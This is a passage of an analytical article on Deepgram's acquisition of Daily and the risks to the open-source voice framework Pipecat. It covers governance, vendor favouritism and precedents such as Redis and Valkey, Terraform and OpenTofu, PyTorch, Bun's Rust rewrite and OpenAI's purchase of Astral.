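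The maintainers helped Cartesia by changing this setting, and they did so before Deepgram had announced the deal. If they had left it alone, a developer comparing voices would have concluded that Cartesia was slow and perhaps chosen Deepgram, without learning that a Pipecat setting was the cause. Pipecat has more than 200 integrations and many such settings, which someone has to keep up to date. That same month, Backman merged a change to Pipecat's default Grok language model. A rival would look worse than it was if Pipecat's default for it were always one model behind.

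Version 1.2.0 also let developers using Deepgram's text-to-speech opt out of the programme through which Deepgram uses customers' data to improve its models. Deepgram benefits if developers never notice the option, so how prominently Pipecat's documentation mentions it will be a small test of the maintainers' independence.

Documentation can also steer developers. Pipecat's already recommends only Daily's transport for production. This effect may grow as people leave more of the programming to AI. Pipecat's setup tool recommends building with a coding agent and connects that agent to the Pipecat Context Hub, which provides current information about the framework. If most of the examples there used Flux, coding agents would probably put Flux into many new projects, in some cases without the developer having chosen it.

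The maintainers also decide which suppliers' connectors go in the main package. Other suppliers can publish their own, which Pipecat lists separately as community integrations. A new competitor on that list would still work with Pipecat, but it would have to update its own connector whenever a change to the framework required it.

Deepgram's broadest influence is over the roadmap, because time Pipecat's maintainers spend on one feature isn't available for another. They have already spent some on the Real-Time Context Standard. Their examples cover ten providers, so the work doesn't obviously favour Deepgram's own voice technology. But no other speech company had the chance to design a standard for Pipecat and announce it alongside an acquisition.

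### What would restrain Deepgram?

Rivals on the committee could at least see what was happening. If an AssemblyAI pull request sat untouched for two months while Deepgram's went through in a day, AssemblyAI could raise it at a meeting and, if that failed, in public. To do this, it would need access to the facts more than a majority. Pull requests took six days on average to close in 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, which is a useful baseline. Anyone can calculate the same figure for each supplier, even without a seat on the committee.

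Deepgram also has a commercial reason to avoid favouritism, which could drive away the developers it bought Daily to reach. Pipecat needs its suppliers' help with integrations, and a supplier that suspected unfair treatment could put its effort into LiveKit's framework instead. LiveKit's framework is a realistic alternative, with 15,400 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) to Pipecat's 17,500.

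Forking Pipecat is the last resort. It would make sense after something drastic, such as the removal of every rival speech model, because many companies would then have a reason to share the cost. But no supplier would help fund a team of engineers just because its new voice reached Pipecat three weeks after Deepgram's. The ability to fork therefore probably limits how far Deepgram could go, but leaves it plenty of room to favour itself a little.

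### Version 1.16.0

Pipecat's November release, version 1.16.0, is the first evidence of how its developers treat Deepgram's competitors since learning that Deepgram will be their employer. The table compares the services listed in that release with those Ecosyste.ms recorded in April.

| Type of service | April 2026 | Version 1.16.0 | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text | 17 | 25 | 8 | 0 |
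| Text-to-speech | 27 | 32 | 7 | 2 |
| Speech-to-speech | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Transport | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Every speech-to-text competitor on the April list is still there, along with newcomers such as Mistral, Meta and Rime. LiveKit's transport remains, and Vonage's is new. The two missing text-to-speech services are Hume and LMNT. Their removal is weak evidence of favouritism, because it may well have happened before the deal and suppliers sometimes withdraw products. Hume is still listed under models that classify speech.

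AssemblyAI's text-to-speech is the most interesting addition. It was probably quite new, since Hermes Frangoudis of Agora cited it on 29 October as a sign of where the market was going. Pipecat's official release supported it two weeks later. The maintainers added this new product from one of Deepgram's closest rivals at about the time they were preparing to join Deepgram.

Development didn't slow down either. The maintainers merged 286 pull requests in the 31 days before the announcement and 311 in the 29 days after it, according to Trendshift's daily figures.

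This rules out a sudden removal of competitors' integrations, which was never likely. Most of the integrations were there in April, and the maintainers may have finished many of the others before 29 October. Deepgram may not have owned Daily when version 1.16.0 came out. A list of names also doesn't show whether each service works equally well, or how long its supplier waited for its integration. A better test, once the deal has closed, will be how quickly Pipecat supports the next few models from Deepgram, AssemblyAI and ElevenLabs.

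### Rules at other foundations

Other projects publish much more about who is in charge. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body for open-source AI agent software, lists the eight members of its technical committee, one each from Anthropic, Microsoft, Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and AWS. Block has only one seat, even though its representative created Goose, an open-source agent. AAIF's *Governing Board* also lists names and employers, including the chair, David Nalley of AWS.

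A developer can see at once from a list like this whether one company dominates. The Pipecat Foundation could publish one in an afternoon. Some members may have wanted to wait for the acquisition to close. That would be a reasonable explanation for why the foundation hasn't published a list yet, but it would be less convincing by the spring.

Eight employers in eight seats could still be a coincidence, so a written limit is safer. Python, the language Pipecat uses, has one in its governance document, PEP 13. At most two of the five members of Python's steering council may work for the same employer. If a job change puts the council over the limit, someone has to resign.

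The part about changing jobs would be useful for Pipecat because an acquisition can also give one company an extra seat. Inworld and Ultravox both have models that work with Pipecat. If each had held a seat in September, Inworld's acquisition of Ultravox would have given it two by October.

Python's core developers elect its council. Copying only that rule would do little for Pipecat, since its most active developers would largely be Deepgram staff. Pipecat would also need Python's limit on members from one employer, and the limit would have to cover maintainers as well as the committee. AssemblyAI's committee seat won't help it get code into a release if every maintainer who can approve the code works for Deepgram. The foundation could fix this by appointing a few maintainers from other companies and letting them approve changes without Deepgram's agreement.

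## How have similar promises about open-source projects turned out?

Deepgram has owned Pipecat for a few weeks at most, so there is little evidence yet of whether it will keep its promise. Other cases have run for longer. Redis and HashiCorp changed the licences of popular projects, and users responded with forks. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation. Anthropic bought the maker of Bun, and OpenAI agreed to buy Astral. Both buyers gave assurances about the companies' free developer tools.

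These cases are not a representative sample. Redis and Terraform are well known because their licence changes were controversial, while few people write about a company that keeps its word or a small project that is abandoned after a sale. The two licence changes among these five cases therefore can't be used to estimate how likely Deepgram is to change Pipecat's licence. The cases are more useful for showing how a promise can fail and what users can do about it.

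### Redis and Valkey

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory, which makes it fast. Salvatore Sanfilippo created it in 2009 and released it under the BSD 3-Clause licence, which is Pipecat's licence plus a rule against using the authors' names to promote other products. In 2015 Sanfilippo joined Redis Labs, which sold hosted Redis databases and later shortened its name to Redis.

In August 2018 the company behind the Redis database put a more restrictive licence on some of its add-ons. Users worried that the database would be next, and Redis (2018) assured them that its licence "will always remain BSD".

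The promise lasted five years and seven months. In March 2024 the company announced that it would release versions from 7.4 onwards under a choice of two licences. Neither is open source, and both restrict competitors from selling Redis as a hosted service. *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* (Willison, 2024) reports that more than 700 people had contributed to the project by then.

Redis already had a committee similar to the one planned for Pipecat. When Sanfilippo stepped back in 2020, a core team of five took over. Three worked for the company, while Madelyn Olson worked for Amazon and Zhao Zhao for Alibaba. By 2021 the company had also acquired the trademark from Sanfilippo, according to Valkey's *Documentation*, whose history page is marked as still under review. The two outsiders didn't prevent the new licences, which the company announced and added to the code on the same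 day.

But outside contributors could leave, and eight days after the change, six of them from Alibaba, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Huawei and Tencent launched a fork at the Linux Foundation. They called it Valkey because the company owned the old name. Three weeks later they had a first release and the support of seven more companies. The Linux Foundation's *Forking Ahead* reports that more than 20 organisations supported the fork within the first few months.

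Redis partly reversed its 2024 licence change in May 2025. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (2025) that the change had "achieved our goal", because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with the community. From version 8, users can choose the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share its source code.

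Redis's choice of the AGPL was odd, since the company had dropped that licence from its add-ons in 2018. It had done so partly because the AGPL didn't stop cloud companies from selling hosted versions and partly because some large customers forbade their developers to use it. Users got an open-source Redis back, but without the freedom to build closed products that the BSD licence had given them. In The Stack's article *Redis reverts to open source*, Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, said of the change, "we wonder how long for".

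Valkey stayed active after Redis became open source again. *Two Years of Valkey* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, found that Valkey had received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months. Amazon supplied 30 of the contributors RedMonk could identify, and Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google supplied at least three each. RedMonk warned that commits don't measure how many people use either database. Amazon and Google are RedMonk customers.

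The fork was still busy in late 2026. At its October conference, Olson reported the most active quarter for contributions so far (Pham, 2026, *ValkeyConf 2026*), and Valkey (2026) announced version 9.2 on 19 November. Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine steering committee members, including Olson and Zhao, who work for eight different companies.

Redict, another fork of Redis, shut down in November 2026 after failing to build a sustainable community. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) gives Valkey's success as one of the reasons.

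### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform automatically sets up servers and networks that engineers describe in text files. HashiCorp owned the name and published the code under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes changed files to share the changes.

HashiCorp's public commitment was vaguer than Redis's because it praised open source but promised nothing about a licence. In the company's 2021 prospectus, its founders wrote that open source "has always played a critical role in infrastructure software", as quoted in Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL, an era of open-source software might be ending*.

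On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp (2023) announced that future releases of Terraform and its other main products would use the Business Source License. Most users could carry on as before, because HashiCorp's *Business Source License* allows companies to use the software in production as long as they don't offer it to others in competition with HashiCorp's paid versions. According to *HashiCorp's New Licensing* (Mitchell, 2023), new code moves to the Mozilla Public License after four years, so code published in late 2023 becomes open source in late 2027.

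The companies most at risk were those that sold services around Terraform. Five of them, Spacelift, Harness, Gruntwork, env0 and Scalr, sponsored a fork under the old licence. The Linux Foundation accepted it as OpenTofu 41 days after HashiCorp's announcement, according to the timeline in Voss's *The Terms You Did Not Sign*. By January 2024, users could download a version that could directly replace Terraform.

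Unlike Redis, HashiCorp hasn't gone back to an open-source licence. IBM announced in April 2024 that it would buy the company for $6.4bn, and the BSL was still in place in July 2026.

OpenTofu has lasted too. In April 2025 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts software for running cloud services. It joined at the entry level, called Sandbox on CNCF's *OpenTofu* page. By March 2026 it had more than 10 million downloads from GitHub, according to CNCF's *OpenTofu Day 2024* (2026). That number overstates its popularity, because automated systems often download a tool again for every job.

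A large customer's experience is better evidence. Fidelity Investments uses Terraform and OpenTofu to manage 4 million cloud resources for more than 2,000 applications, and it described moving to OpenTofu in stages, according to TurboGeek's *OpenTofu vs Terraform in 2026*. Fidelity gave this account in an interview hosted by OpenTofu, which was unlikely to choose an unhappy customer.

### PyTorch

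PyTorch is a framework for building and training neural networks. Facebook's AI researchers released it in 2016, under a licence similar to Pipecat's. In September 2022 Facebook, by then called Meta, moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, and promised to keep investing in it and using it for its own AI work.

The PyTorch Foundation's founding board had members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Google sat on it even though it had its own competing framework, TensorFlow. Meta gave up the PyTorch name, which now belongs to the Linux Foundation.

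Meta kept a lot of influence over the code. The board manages money, events and the trademark, while maintainers make the technical decisions. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, so they can keep them if they change jobs, but many of the most senior ones worked for Meta before the move and stayed there afterwards.

The arrangement has held up well. PyTorch kept its licence, and users had no reason to organise a fork. In 2025 the foundation took in other projects, including vLLM, which runs language models efficiently, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators and its longtime leader, left Meta and the project that November, and development continued without a break.

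It helped that Meta doesn't sell PyTorch. It uses the framework to build its own products, so it benefits when NVIDIA or AMD pays engineers to make PyTorch run faster on their chips. Deepgram also benefits when other companies improve Pipecat, but it sells models that compete with theirs.

### Bun and Astral

Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, is a closer match for Pipecat. A small start-up made it, gave it away and then sold itself to Anthropic, an AI company whose coding agent, Claude Code, already ran on Bun. Jarred Sumner began work on Bun in 2021, and the start-up had raised $26m but had no revenue when Anthropic bought it in December 2025.

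When Bun announced its sale to Anthropic, it promised to remain open source under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Pipecat's. It also said that the same team would keep working on it in public and that it would be "extremely actively maintained". Anthropic also promised to keep the licence. The companies didn't set up a foundation, so Anthropic gained control of the whole project.

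Anthropic does not appear to have changed the licence, and Sumner's team still publishes new versions. But within six months of the sale, the team had rewritten all of Bun in a different programming language.

The rewrite of Bun began as an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude translated the code from Zig to Rust. After users noticed it, Sumner wrote on 5 May 2026 that the discussion was an overreaction and that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". heise's *AI Porting* reported that the team merged the rewrite, a change of about a million lines, into the main version of Bun nine days later.

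Bun (2026) explained that the old code kept producing crashes and memory leaks, many of which Rust would prevent. The post disclosed that Sumner worked for Anthropic and had used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, suspected another motive, which could exist alongside the first: a successful rewrite would be good publicity for Anthropic's models.

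Users then waited 100 days for the next stable version of Bun, from 12 May to 20 August. Before that, Bun hadn't gone a calendar month without a release since November 2022. Sumner had first announced the new version for 7 July. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen collected the missed dates and the replies of annoyed users, one of whom was switching to another programming language.

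Anthropic's Claude Code had used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, two months before the stable release. Willison (2026) confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by searching the program's files, but added that anyone could already install a test build of the new Bun. Anthropic wasn't keeping the code to itself, but most companies wouldn't be willing to rely on it until the stable release.

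When version 1.4 did arrive, it was a big improvement by the team's own measures. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and up to 35 per cent lower memory use. Bun also passed 1,517 more of the tests written for Node.js, the established program it aims to replace. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) reports that Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, had moved to version 1.4.4 by 30 October. Bun's monthly downloads had already tripled, from 7.2 million in October 2025 to 22 million by July.

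The promise that the same team would work on Bun turned out to mean less than users might have assumed, because a team can stay on a project while its job changes a great deal. In one summer month, by Piirainen's count, a bot made 15,800 commits to Bun and Sumner made 790. The change had started before the sale. In the months leading up to it, a Claude bot was already getting more pull requests merged than any person.

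A more recent example is OpenAI's purchase of Astral, which makes uv, a tool that installs Python packages, and Ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes. When OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 19 March, it wrote that it "plans to support" Astral's open-source products after the deal closes, which is more a statement of intent than a guarantee. Astral wrote that it would "keep building in the open".

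Some Python developers were unconvinced. One offered to help fund and develop any fork in a forum thread, *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*. Astral kept releasing its tools in public, including new versions of Ruff and uv in late July. *Ruff v0.16.0* (Westbrook, 2026) announced that Ruff would check 413 rules by default instead of 59, and *Release 0.12.0* (Astral, 2026) described a similarly large update to uv. Four months of normal releases is a good start, but Redis kept its promise for more than five years before breaking it.

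### How does Pipecat compare?

The table shows each project when its owner changed the licence, created the foundation or announced the sale.

| Project | Licence | Independent foundation | Main developers' employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis, 2024 | BSD 3-Clause | None | Redis, but two of the five maintainers worked elsewhere |
| Terraform, 2023 | MPL 2.0 | None | HashiCorp |
| PyTorch, 2022 | BSD-style | Created by the move | Meta, with many contributors elsewhere |
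| Bun, 2025 | MIT | None | Bun's start-up, then Anthropic |
| Astral's tools, 2026 | MIT, Apache 2.0 | None | Astral, to join OpenAI |
| Pipecat, 2026 | BSD 2-Clause | Announced with the sale | Daily, to join Deepgram |

Redis is the most worrying precedent for Pipecat's licence. Its licence terms were almost the same as Pipecat's, and its owner made a promise at least as clear as Deepgram's, but neither the licence nor the promise kept later versions open. The licence did let the Valkey fork start with all the existing code, and Pipecat's would let a fork do the same.

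Deepgram has less reason than Redis had to break its promise. Redis and HashiCorp had paid to develop their software and wanted to stop other companies from making money from it. A company that sells hosted Pipecat agents competes with Pipecat Cloud, but its customers may still pay Deepgram for speech models. Deepgram's incentives could change if hosting became a large part of its business. If Amazon then offered a cheaper version of Pipecat Cloud, Deepgram would be in much the same position as Redis in 2024.

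Redis also broke its promise under a chief executive who hadn't been there when the company made it. Deepgram's management may be sincere, but a new chief executive or owner could decide differently. It would be welcome if Deepgram treated Pipecat well in the first year, but that would be little evidence of how it will treat the project in 2032.

Having a foundation from the start should put Pipecat in a better position than Redis, Terraform or Bun, but how much better depends on what the foundation owns. Redis gave outsiders seats on its core team but kept the trademark, so the people who wanted to continue under the old licence had to start again under a new name. Meta gave away the PyTorch name. If the Pipecat Foundation gets the name and the repository, Deepgram will have to use a different name for any closed version it later makes.

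A foundation could also help with decisions beyond the licence. Nobody outside Anthropic could make Sumner's team delay its rewrite or publish a plan first. Pipecat's steering committee might be able to require this of Pipecat's developers, if it has a say in technical matters. But it could also delay improvements. Bun's users did end up with faster software, and a committee of competitors might have argued about the rewrite for a year.

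Pipecat's biggest weakness is that its main developers will all work for Deepgram. Valkey, a fork of Redis, could start in eight days because engineers at Amazon, Alibaba and other companies had worked on Redis for years. Two of them had been maintainers. Most of Pipecat's outside contributors have made only one or two changes, so finding people who understood the whole framework well enough to run a fork would probably take months, unless some of Daily's engineers left Deepgram to join it.

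OpenTofu is a more encouraging example, because its sponsors sold services around Terraform and still had a working replacement within five months. But their businesses depended on Terraform. AssemblyAI and ElevenLabs can also reach developers through LiveKit, so they could abandon Pipecat more easily than Spacelift could abandon Terraform. Companies already running large numbers of Pipecat agents would have the most to lose, and they would do well to agree on a single fork, since Redict couldn't survive alongside Valkey.
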